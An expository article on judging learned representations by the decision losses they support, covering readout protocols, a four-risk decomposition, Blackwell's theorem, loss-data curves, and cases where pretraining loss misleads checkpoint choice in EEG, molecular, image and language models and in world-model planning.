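# Evaluating learned representations by the decisions they support

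## Representations, readouts and the loss from decisions

A learned representation, which many researchers call an embedding, is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from an image, a text or some other input, for later programs to use in place of that input. Search engines, medical image readers, content filters and robots all rely on representations, and a single one often serves tasks its makers never had in mind. Partly for that reason, people usually judge a representation by a proxy measure rather than by how well those tasks go. The proxy may be the model's error on its training objective, an average score over a benchmark, or a similarity score between two representations. Experiments are needed to find out whether the proxy picks out the representation that leads to the best decisions.

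Suppose an email program alerts its user to urgent messages. One part, the encoder, turns each message into, say, 500 numbers, which are the representation. The company that built the encoder trained it to guess words deleted from ordinary text, because such text is plentiful and needs no labels. The error on those guesses is the training loss. A much smaller part, the readout, uses the 500 numbers to choose whether to alert the user. Flagging urgent mail is the downstream task. The user cares about the decision loss, which is the average harm done by the program's choices, where different mistakes can do different amounts of harm. A needless alert is a nuisance, while a missed message may lose a contract. The training loss doesn't account for the harm from either mistake.

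### How people test a representation

Four protocols are common, and they differ mainly in how much work they leave to the readout.

Nearest neighbours needs no training. The evaluator stores some labelled messages, finds the ones whose numbers are closest to those of a new message, and copies their majority label. This assumes that nearby messages tend to share a label. If messages cluster by sender instead of urgency, the method can fail even though the numbers encode urgency.

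With the encoder frozen, a linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Using a linear probe assumes that urgency lies along a single direction in the space of representations. A small neural network can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, so it doesn't require a single direction, but it needs more labels and has more settings to tune. A flexible enough network can also learn so much of the task itself that its score reveals little about the encoder.

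Fine-tuning trains the encoder further, together with the readout, on the task. The resulting score measures how good a starting point the encoder provides, but the fine-tuned representation may differ considerably from the original. The score is therefore unreliable for a team that plans to deploy the encoder frozen.

Linear probes were the standard for years. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) cites two findings against them. Hénaff and colleagues found that linear-probe results were largely uncorrelated with accuracy when labels are scarce, and Resnick and colleagues found that they do not predict how well a representation transfers across tasks. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* compares a range of vision encoders and finds that accuracy-based rankings become inconsistent when evaluators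 use several kinds of readout.

The usual summary for yes-or-no tasks is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the readout gives a random urgent message a higher score than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the program's alert threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models. It is awkward for judging decisions because a program in use has one threshold and a particular loss for each kind of error.

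Evaluators also choose which data to test on. An ordinary test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, for instance mail from another firm. Only the second kind can expose a readout that relies on a quirk of the training source, such as the signature of a manager who writes only in emergencies.

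### Good reconstruction, bad decisions

Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers, a and b. The number a has variance 100, and b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the email program, a might be the length of a message and b its urgency. The encoder can keep only one of the two, and its designers judge it by reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the input and the best guess at the input from the code.

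A code that keeps only a reproduces a exactly. The best estimate of b is then 0, which is always off by 1, so the reconstruction error is 1. If the code keeps only b, the best estimate of a is its mean and the error is 100, so the first code is better by this measure.

Now suppose the right decision depends only on b. Failing to act when b = +1 gives a loss of 10, and acting when b = −1, a false alarm, gives a loss of 1. Someone who knows only a knows nothing about b, which is +1 in half the cases. Never acting therefore gives an average loss of 5. Always acting gives an average loss of 0.5, and no other use of a does better. Someone who knows b can reduce the loss to 0.

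So the ranking reverses, and a better readout cannot change that. Reconstruction error weights each part of the input by its variance, while decision loss weights it by the consequences of getting it wrong. Variance partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units. If a were measured in units ten times as large, its variance would fall to 1 and the two codes would tie. The two measures can agree. If the decision loss had depended on a, training for reconstruction would have kept the right number.

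### Four risks and three gaps

When a program built on a representation performs badly, the fault may lie with the representation, with the kind of readout, or with the readout's training. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate these causes by comparing four average losses, which they call risks. They devised the scheme for an audit of language-model features, but it works for any choice from a finite set of options:

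- R(full) is the lowest loss possible with full information about each case.
- R(best) is the lowest loss of any readout whatever that has only the representation to go on.
- R(allowed) is the lowest loss within a permitted family of readouts, such as linear ones.
- R(fitted) is the loss of the readout that somebody actually trained.

Each line allows less freedom than the one above it, so R(full) ≤ R(best) ≤ R(allowed) ≤ R(fitted). The information gap, R(best) − R(full), is the loss due to information the representation dropped. The accessibility gap, R(allowed) − R(best), is the added loss from restricting the readout. The fitting gap, R(fitted) − R(allowed), comes from imperfect training or too few examples. The three gaps sum to R(fitted) − R(full). Better training can shrink the fitting gap and a richer readout can shrink the accessibility gap, but the information gap closes only when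 the readout receives different input.

In the example above, the code that keeps a has an information gap of 0.5. An encoder can produce an accessibility gap by storing b as two signs, s and t, where s is the result of a coin flip and t = s × b. Neither sign alone helps predict b. Their product is always b, so a readout that multiplies them makes no mistakes and the information gap is zero.

A linear readout cannot multiply the two values in a pair. The four possible pairs are the corners of a square, and acting is correct only at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). A linear readout acts on one side of a straight line. Any side that contains both of these corners also contains the centre of the square, and therefore at least one of the other two corners. The best linear rule therefore gives a false alarm at one corner, which occurs a quarter of the time and has a loss of 1, so its expected loss is 0.25.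 Failing to act at one of the correct corners instead would give an expected loss of a quarter of 10, or 2.5. The accessibility gap is 0.25, although the representation is missing no information.

The size of that gap depends on the family of readouts as much as on the code. Li and Shen's restricted rules use a weighted sum as the probability of each action, with no threshold. With the two signs, such a rule acts equally often, on average, whether b is +1 or −1, so the best it can achieve is 0.5, the same as always acting.

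Training the linear readout for accuracy can create a fitting gap, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Every line that gets three corners right scores 75 percent, whether the fourth corner is a false alarm or a miss. If training produces a line whose one error is a miss, the loss is 2.5 and the fitting gap is 2.25. The table gives the four risks for each code. The last column is for the linear readout with the largest loss among those tied for the highest accuracy.

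| What the code keeps | R(full) | R(best) | R(allowed), linear | R(fitted), for accuracy, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b as the product of two signs | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

R(best) is easy to compute for codes with finitely many values. The evaluator groups the cases that share a value, picks the action with the lowest average loss for each group, and adds up the losses over the groups. This is harder for real representations because, with 500 continuous numbers, nearly every case in a sample has its own vector, so an unrestricted readout can memorise the sample and the measured information gap vanishes. For the same reason, a failed probe does not prove that information is missing.

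### Blackwell's theorem

All of these quantities are defined for a particular decision. An evaluator who does not know the task would like a representation that is at least as good as its rival for every decision and every loss function. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this happens for "experiments", his term for any source of signals whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. A representation is an experiment in this sense.

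In words: one representation is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the other can arise from it by adding noise. In symbols, let P(u | s) be the probability that representation U takes the value u when the state is s, and Q(v | s) the same for V. The lowest decision loss from U is

L(U) = Σᵤ minₐ Σₛ c(a, s) P(u | s) p(s),

where c(a, s) is the cost of action a in state s and p(s) is how often s occurs. For each value u, that is, take the action with the lowest expected cost, then add up. The theorem holds that L(U) ≤ L(V) for every cost function c and every p if and only if there are probabilities K(v | u), the same for all states, with

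Q(v | s) = Σᵤ K(v | u) P(u | s) for all v and s.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the same statement in *Multi-agent decision making*, with payoffs instead of costs. They also translate its terms into those of classification, where the state is the true class and the action is the predicted label.

Whoever has U can draw a value v at random from K(v | u) and then act as the owner of V would. The results match in every state, so U cannot be worse than V. The deeper result is the converse, that if no such K exists, V beats U for some decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removes that restriction.

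In most pairs of representations, neither is a noisy copy of the other. For example, suppose one detector of b signals every time b = +1 but also half the time when b = −1, while another never signals when b = −1 but catches only half of the cases with b = +1. Acting on the signal gives 75 percent accuracy with either detector, and both have an AUROC of 0.75. If a miss carries a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the lowest achievable average loss is 0.25 with the first detector. With the second it is 0.5, because misses are so harmful that the best policy is to act even when there is no signal. If the losses for a miss and a false alarm are swapped, the two detectors' results swap as well, so which detector is better depends on how harmful each mistake is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) makes the parallel point that two sets of human probability judgments with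 identical resolution, a standard measure of how well judgments separate the outcomes, can support opposite decisions when the threshold for intervening changes.

Learned encoders are, if anything, harder to rank. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, restate the theorem for embedding models and note that two of them are "generally not comparable". An ordinary encoder adds no noise of its own, so if tasks may concern any aspect of the input, it dominates another encoder only when the other's output can be calculated from its own. If it drops even one detail that the other keeps, it does not dominate. The codes for a and b are the extreme case.

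One way to get more out of the comparison is to restrict the decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an order due to Lehmann that considers only problems in which states and actions run from low to high and higher actions have larger payoffs in higher states. This order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's. Another way is to measure how far dominance fails. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines an informativeness gap, the largest payoff advantage that one predictor of a yes-or-no outcome has over another across all decisions, after putting payoffs on a common scale. If the two detectors above report correct probabilities for b, the formula gives a gap of one sixth in each direction, so each detector is better by that amount for some decision.

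Darrin and colleagues take the graded approach to encoders. They start from deficiency, which measures how closely the best noisy transformation of one representation can approximate another. It bounds the difference in error rate between the two on any classification task, assuming the best possible readouts. Deficiency is hard to estimate, so they instead measure how much one encoder's output reduces uncertainty about another's, and score each encoder by its median over all the others. The score uses no labels, yet the resulting ranking correlates at 0.90 with performance on 56 language tasks and at 0.94 with performance on 31 molecular tasks, with small neural networks as readouts. This is strong evidence that a proxy can rank encoders by general usefulness, which makes it a sensible way to decide which to try first. It is weaker guidance for a user with a single task where some errors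 matter much more than others, because the order of two encoders can reverse on one task even when the correlation across many tasks is high. There is not yet a practical test for full Blackwell dominance between language-model representations, which Paxton (2026) lists as an open problem in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*.

### Loss against the number of labels

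Blackwell's comparison also assumes that every user has a perfect readout. Under that assumption, no representation can beat the raw input, because the encoder only computes a function of that input. People still use encoders because a good representation lets a readout learn from hundreds of labelled examples when raw data might require a million. Whitney and colleagues measure this effect with what they call the loss-data curve. For each number n of labelled examples, they train a readout on the frozen representation and measure its loss on fresh data. The curve plots L(n), the average of this loss over several draws of the examples.

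The curve falls early when the representation is easy to learn from and ends low when it retains what the task needs. If the vertical axis shows decision loss and training eventually finds the best allowed readout, the far right of the curve is above R(full) by the information gap plus the accessibility gap, and the extra height further left is the fitting gap.

The usual scores summarize this curve. Validation loss is its height at one chosen n. Mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the labels, corresponds to the height at infinitely many examples with an unrestricted readout, so it ignores how many examples the readout needs to learn. It is also limited as a measure of content. Darrin and colleagues point out that one representation can have higher mutual information than another on every possible task without satisfying Blackwell's condition, so some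 decision may still go better with the other.

Minimum description length is the area under the curve up to n, or L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n). The name comes from data compression. A sender could transmit the labels one at a time to someone who already has the representations, retraining the readout after each label and using its predictions to shorten the code for the next. Better predictions make the message shorter. When labels are partly random, even a perfect readout has some loss on each label, so the total grows without limit as n increases.

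Whitney and colleagues propose two summaries of the loss curve, both based on a target loss ε at which the task counts as solved. Surplus description length sums the loss above ε, Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), with i running from 1 upwards. Epsilon sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. If the data run out before the curve reaches ε, both give only a lower bound.

The choice of target matters because the curves for two representations can cross. In a constructed case from the same paper, each input is a string of d random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the label, flipped at random in a fraction α of cases. The other is the raw string. With d = 20 and α = 0.1, the noisy label gives 90 percent accuracy from the start and never improves. The raw string gives roughly 50 percent accuracy with 10 labelled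 examples. With 30, a readout that solves the resulting equations has a probability above 99.9 percent of recovering the secret positions, after which it makes no mistakes. The noisy label has an information gap, which more data cannot close. The raw string has only a fitting gap, which is very large at 10 examples and almost gone at 30.

The ranking of real encoders can also change. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to encode the digit images as a few numbers and reconstruct them.

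| Measure | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss, 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Description length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder comes first on both older measures, but with 31,936 it has the worst validation loss of the three. The representation with the shortest description length also changes, from the autoencoder to the photograph network. On a larger task, tagging words with their parts of speech from the layers of the language model ELMo, the best layer by description length also changed with the number of examples. It was the lowest layer at 461 examples and the middle layer at 474,838.

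The best representation still depends on the target chosen. At a target of 0.1, the photograph network needs by far the fewest labels. At a looser target of 0.75, the autoencoder needs the fewest, reaching it within 60 labels when the others had not. But the ranking now depends on a level of performance that the user can justify, rather than on the size of a dataset, which is often an accident of what somebody collected. Whitney and colleagues also allow measures other than the logarithmic loss they use, provided that performance improves steadily with data, so the target can be set in terms of decision loss. For the email program, the result could be the number of labelled messages needed before the average cost of its mistakes drops below a stated sum. The answer still depends on the training method and the kind of readout, so anyone who reports it has to name both.

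## When pretraining loss falls and task performance gets worse

Most large encoders go through a long stage of training on unlabelled data, called pretraining, before anyone trains a readout for a particular task. During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they may repeat the run with different settings. The usual rule of thumb for choosing among these copies is to keep the one with the lowest pretraining loss.

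There are good reasons to judge models by their pretraining loss. A model can't guess a missing word or a hidden piece of an image well without picking up regularities in the data, and many tasks depend on the same regularities. The loss is also easy to measure, since it needs no labels and developers track it anyway. In language models, it falls predictably as model size, data and computing power grow, and scores on tasks have often improved at the same time. According to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026), that pattern reinforced the habit of using loss to choose models, decide when to stop training and allocate computing power.

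### Brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained ten EEG encoders, with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters, on up to 79,910 hours of recordings. A separate, fixed model translates each short stretch of signal into a code. The encoder receives a recording with half of the stretches hidden and learns to predict the codes of the hidden stretches. The pretraining loss measures how far off its predictions are.

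The team tested the encoders on 23 classification tasks, including sleep staging, emotion recognition, imagined movement and clinical EEG. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one. Each reported figure is an average over all 23 tasks and three training runs with different random seeds.

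Performance peaked before pretraining ended:

| Encoder | Checkpoints (epochs) | Pretraining loss | Readout | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-L, 46 million parameters | 29 → 49 | 6.214 → 6.079 | Fine-tuned | 59.05% → 57.07% |
| Molecule-B, 5.8 million parameters | 9 → 49 | 8.322 → 7.949 | Linear probe | 52.98% → 51.71% |

A two-point difference matters on this benchmark. At its best checkpoint, Atom-L scored 3.61 points higher than the strongest competing encoder, and choosing the checkpoint by pretraining loss would have erased more than half of that lead.

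The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The team picked Atom-L's best checkpoint by the same score it reports, so some of the 59.05 percent may be luck. A third encoder, Molecule-L, also lost about two points after fine-tuning, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. If each task were equally likely to go up or down, 16 or more would still decline about 5 percent of the time. The result is more convincing because the same thing happened in several runs, with both frozen and fine-tuned encoders.

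The two losses in the table don't show which encoder is better, because each collection of recordings had its own set of codes, and the codes in some sets are harder to guess than those in others.

### Molecules

Sagawa and Kojima studied the question more systematically, using models that read molecules as strings of symbols and learn to fill in hidden ones. They varied the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training, one at a time. They then tested each model on 36 tasks, such as predicting the quantum properties of small molecules, using both linear probes and fine-tuning. For each task they calculated a rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance, where a positive value means that models with lower loss tend to do better.

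Across seven models ranging from 0.06 million to 204 million parameters, the correlation was positive for most tasks under both kinds of readout, consistent with the rule of thumb. Across 17 checkpoints from one training run of a 4.87-million-parameter model, the loss kept falling, but the correlation with linear-probe performance was negative for 26 of the 36 tasks. Fine-tuned performance levelled off early. In this run, performance peaked before the model had gone through its training data once, although developers often train such models for several passes.

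Whether pretraining loss is useful for choosing between models depends on how the models differ. A correlation between loss and task performance across model sizes doesn't justify using loss to choose a checkpoint within a training run.

### Image features in DINOv3

DINOv3 is a family of image encoders from Meta. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters, for a million steps. The encoder cuts an image into small square patches and produces one vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image. The image vector is useful for deciding what a picture shows, while the patch vectors matter for dense tasks such as outlining objects or estimating depth, which need an answer at every location.

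The network learns by imitating a "teacher", a slowly updated average of its own earlier weights. One part of the training loss compares image vectors from different crops of the same picture. Another part measures how well the network predicts the teacher's output for patches that are hidden from the network.

The researchers trained linear readouts on checkpoints throughout the run. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, kept rising. Segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object class, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Someone tracking only ImageNet would have kept the last checkpoint and missed the decline in segmentation.

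The change is visible in a map of the cosine similarity between one chosen image patch and all the others. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At 200,000 steps, the map was smooth and concentrated in the right area. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches had become similar to the chosen one. Patch vectors had also moved closer to the vector for the whole image, so they carried less information about their own location.

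The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint as a reference for how similar patches should be to one another. It works as follows:

1. For an image with P patches, scale each patch vector to length 1 and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Compute the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity between patches i and j.
3. Do the same with the earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher.
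4. Add a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two matrices.

If X_S holds the vectors of the network in training and X_G those of the Gram teacher, the penalty is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²_F,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all entries. Suppose two patches on the same dog had a similarity of 0.9 in the early checkpoint and now have 0.6. That entry adds 0.09 to the penalty. If a dog patch and a sky patch have gone from 0.1 to 0.5, that adds 0.16.

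The penalty restricts only the similarities between patch vectors. If training rotates all the vectors together, the Gram matrix stays the same and so does the penalty. The network can therefore keep learning while the relations between patches stay close to those of the earlier checkpoint.

Siméoni and colleagues introduced the penalty only after the first million steps, and performance on dense tasks improved markedly within 10,000 more. Performance improved further when they gave the Gram teacher images at twice the usual resolution and then shrank its patch maps to the normal size, which smoothed out noise. The table compares the versions. ADE20k is a segmentation test scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, and NYU is a depth-estimation test scored by error, so lower is better.

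| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k overlap (%) | NYU depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation improved by 5.4 points, while the ImageNet score fell by 0.2 points. Using a Gram teacher from step 1,000,000 hurt performance because its patch vectors had already deteriorated. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) also avoided a late checkpoint when training an encoder for tissue images, using one from step 200,000 of a 450,000-step run.

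Anchoring also made the patch-level part of the training loss fall faster, while the image-level part hardly changed. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the balance between the two parts is unstable and that the image-level part comes to dominate in long training. This sort of conflict can be missed when only the total loss is tracked.

In October 2026, Weng, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* that anchoring doesn't restore every kind of local information. They measured appearance by how well a linear readout could recover a patch's colours and textures from its vector. They measured correspondence separately, by cropping part of an image and checking whether the crop's patches matched the right region of the original.

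One experiment compared two Gram teachers, an earlier checkpoint of the same model and a model trained without the patch part of the loss. In ViT-B, the smaller of two encoders, matching accuracy rose from 24.8 percent to 30.1 percent with the earlier checkpoint and to 40.8 percent with the model trained without the patch loss. Measures of appearance changed little. In the larger ViT-L, the teacher trained without the patch loss improved all six measures of appearance in the final layer but made matching less accurate. The earlier checkpoint improved segmentation there but worsened object tracking in video.

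Weng and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because anchoring passes on whatever similarities the Gram teacher has and can't supply information the teacher lacks. Their encoders were far smaller than the main DINOv3 model and trained on much less data, so the pattern may be different at full scale. Still, a good segmentation score is not enough to choose a checkpoint for tracking.

### Weight decay in language models

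The same problem comes up when developers choose a training setting such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight in a network slightly at each training step. Each weight shrinks by γλ times its current value, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Many developers set λ to 0.1.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained language models that differed only in λ and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. They used two open model designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, and two training lengths, measured in tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The last column below refers to average performance on six reasoning tasks.

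| Model | Tokens per parameter | λ with lowest pretraining loss | λ with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Selecting by pretraining loss gave too small a value in four of the five groups. It gave the right value in the fifth, the 4-billion-parameter group, but this is weak evidence for the rule because that group contained only three settings (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

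The clearest conflict between pretraining loss and task performance is in the last row. With λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the pretraining losses were 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064. The first two are nearly equal. The third model assigns the correct next token about 9 percent less probability than the first, on a geometric average, but did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, the three models averaged 61, 60 and 56 percent accuracy on five standard benchmarks, and models with lower loss scored higher. Loss was therefore a fair guide to their performance at that point, but it was a poor guide to how well they would learn something new, which Han and colleagues call plasticity.

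### Why the two measures separate

One explanation is that pretraining improves whatever lowers its own loss, and a task may need something else. The codes for a and b in the previous section are an extreme case. DINOv3 provides the best evidence for this explanation. The researchers saw local structure disappear from the patch vectors, and they restored much of it by adding a loss term that depends on that structure. The explanation is also plausible for EEG and molecules, but nobody has identified which information was lost.

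The information a task needs may still be in the representation but be harder for a linear probe to read. This would explain why linear-probe performance declined in the chemical models while fine-tuned performance levelled off. The language-model results also fit this idea. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay generally made the sentiment and topic of a text easier to read with a linear probe, and that models with better probe results also did better after fine-tuning. They also found simpler attention matrices (the parts of the network that relate words to one another) and less overfitting to the training text. These are correlations, and the experiments don't show which of them, if any, causes the better performance. In the EEG study, fine-tuned performance fell as well, so poor linear access can't fully explain the decline there.

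Distribution shift is another possible explanation. If the pretraining data differ from the task data, improving on the pretraining data may do little for task performance. Sagawa and Kojima cite work on machine translation by Isik and colleagues, who found that under a large shift, more pretraining data did not predictably improve task performance. But Sagawa and Kojima also measured their own models' loss on the molecules used in the tasks, and that fell steadily too. Unfamiliar molecules therefore can't explain their result, which reflects a mismatch between filling in symbols and predicting properties.

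Some researchers measure how flat the loss is around the trained weights, meaning how little it rises when the weights change slightly. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that flatness correlated with good transfer among language models. The usual measure is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. In the chemical models, this trace fell almost steadily during training, as the loss did, so it did not reflect the late decline in linear-probe performance. Its correlation with fine-tuned performance was positive for some tasks and negative for others. Because the trace is a single number per checkpoint, it also cannot show that a checkpoint suits one task better than another.

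The size of the representation matters as well. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analysed a simple case in which pretraining finds the directions of greatest variance in unlabelled data and keeps the first m of them. A linear readout then learns the task from n labelled examples. Keeping more directions always reduces reconstruction error on the pretraining data. But the readout then has more weights to estimate from the same examples. When m is smaller than n, one term in the error of those weights is

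m / (n − m) × (label noise + the effect of whatever the representation left out).

With 100 labelled examples, the first factor is about 0.11 for 10 directions, 1 for 50 and 9 for 90.

With plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, a small representation is best if the task depends on the main directions. With many labels, it is better to keep nearly all the directions. This is also better when both kinds of data are scarce, because the estimated directions are then too unreliable to choose between. Njaradi and colleagues found a similar pattern in checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models. With 2,000 labelled examples of a sentiment task, checkpoints with more pretraining gained more from compression. With only about 100 examples, large representations again did best.

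This theory explains why a representation that reconstructs its input better can be worse for a task. It doesn't by itself explain why performance should fall during a training run when the representation's size stays fixed. Smaller representations also aren't always better when labels are limited. The EEG study used at most 40 training windows for each combination of person and class, yet giving the linear readout every patch vector instead of an average raised mean accuracy from 44.74 to 49.61 percent across 26 models.

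### Choosing a checkpoint

Within each group of language models, though, lower pretraining loss tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues call this association suggestive, since no group had more than ten models and leaving out a single one could change the sign of a correlation. Models with extreme weight decay, which pretrained badly, probably account for part of the association, but the loss is still useful for ruling out such models. Han and colleagues add that for very large models, or very long training, a markedly lower loss may outweigh the benefit of plasticity.

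The declines are also small compared with the benefit of pretraining, so a checkpoint from too late in the run is still much better than random weights. The smallest EEG design scored 44.70 percent when fine-tuned from random weights and between 52.91 and 55.34 percent after full pretraining.

Pretraining loss is reasonably reliable for spotting failed runs and for comparing models of different sizes trained with the same data, objective and schedule. It is much less reliable for choosing among the later checkpoints of one run, or among settings such as weight decay that affect how a model learns after pretraining.

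For those choices, Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing the candidates on a small validation set from the intended task. A developer can use the loss to rule out some checkpoints, then train the intended readout on each of the rest. The score should reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, which none of these studies' scores did. The final score should come from test data that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

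This test has to use the same readout that will be used in practice. Of the 325 possible pairs of pretrained EEG encoders, 80 ranked in a different order under fine-tuning than under linear probing. If one encoder has to serve several tasks, the best checkpoint may differ between them. Before anchoring, DINOv3's segmentation performance peaked at around 200,000 steps, while its ImageNet accuracy was still rising at a million.

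## World models: prediction error and long-range planning

A latent world model predicts how a representation will change when an agent acts. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to try out actions before taking them. The models are trained to reduce prediction error. Planners need good predictions, so this proxy looks closer to the real task than guessing deleted words does. But a planner uses the predictions only to choose between actions, and a model with low prediction error can still lead it to choose the wrong one.

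### How a planner uses predictions

The model has an encoder and a predictor. The predictor takes the vector for the current camera image and an action, and predicts the vector for the next image. Most of the studies below involve LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues introduced in 2026. It learns its encoder and predictor together from recorded images and actions, and represents each image by 192 numbers. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the actual next image, plus a penalty that stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector.

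One-step prediction error measures how accurate the predictor is when it starts from real images. To plan further ahead, the planner has to feed each prediction back in as the next input, which produces a rollout. Errors can build up over the rollout because the predictor works from its own slightly wrong outputs instead of the encoded images it was trained on.

The goal is usually an image too. LeWorldModel's planner searches for a way to reach it with the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated sampling:

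1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw 300 random sequences of actions.
3. Roll the model forward through each sequence, and compute the cost ‖ẑ − z_goal‖², the squared distance between the last predicted vector ẑ and the goal's vector.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
5. Adjust the sampling distribution to fit the elites, and draw 300 new sequences from it. Repeat for 30 rounds.
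6. Carry out the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

Each sequence covers five model steps, and each model step covers five steps in the environment, so the planner looks 25 environment steps ahead.

The planner chooses which sequences to keep in each round only by the order of their costs. In *CARE-WM*, Lin and Zhao (2026) distinguish two ways this order can be wrong. The rollout may end at the wrong vector, or it may be right but the distance between vectors may be a poor guide to how close the agent is to its goal. In a building with two rooms, for example, a spot just across the wall from the goal may look closer than a spot on the way to the door.

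### Objective mismatch

In 2020, Lambert and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" for the problem of training a model to predict accurately and then using it for control. Farahmand and colleagues had already tried to bring the two objectives together in 2017 by proposing value-aware losses, which count a prediction error only to the extent that it changes the estimated value of the predicted state, meaning the reward an agent can expect from there on. Confusing two states of equal value therefore does not add to the loss. Grimm and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2020, calling two models value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they lead to the same updates of the estimated values, even if their predictions are quite different.

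The mismatch is easiest to see in a model whose representation has collapsed. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests LeWorldModel without the penalty that keeps vectors apart. The model's prediction error five steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths, while planning success on four tasks fell from 92, 88, 55.6 and 74 percent to 2, 40, 18 and 48 percent. Most of these success rates are rough because they come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the cause is clear enough. If all images have nearly the same vector, the next vector is trivial to predict and the distance to the goal is almost uninformative. For the same reason, raw prediction errors can't be compared between models with different encoders.

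### The shared part and the action-relative part

A model with lower prediction error can lead a planner to a worse decision. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, whose true outcomes are 0 and 1, and the goal is 2. The second action is right because it ends closer to the goal. A model that predicts −3 and −2 has a mean squared error of 9, but the planner still chooses the second action because −2 is closer to the goal. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an error of 0.36, but the planner chooses the first action. A third model predicts 3 and 4. Its error is also 9, but its predictions overshoot the goal, so the planner wrongly chooses the first action.

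What separates these cases is how the error divides between the actions. For K actions from the same starting point, let pⱼ be the predicted outcome of action j and zⱼ the true one, and let p̄ and z̄ be the averages over all the actions. Then

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

The first term on the right is the shared error, which is common to all the actions. The second is the action-relative error, the model's error in predicting how each action's outcome differs from the average. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes and the split is exact.

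| Predictions | Shared error | Action-relative error | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Right |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Wrong |
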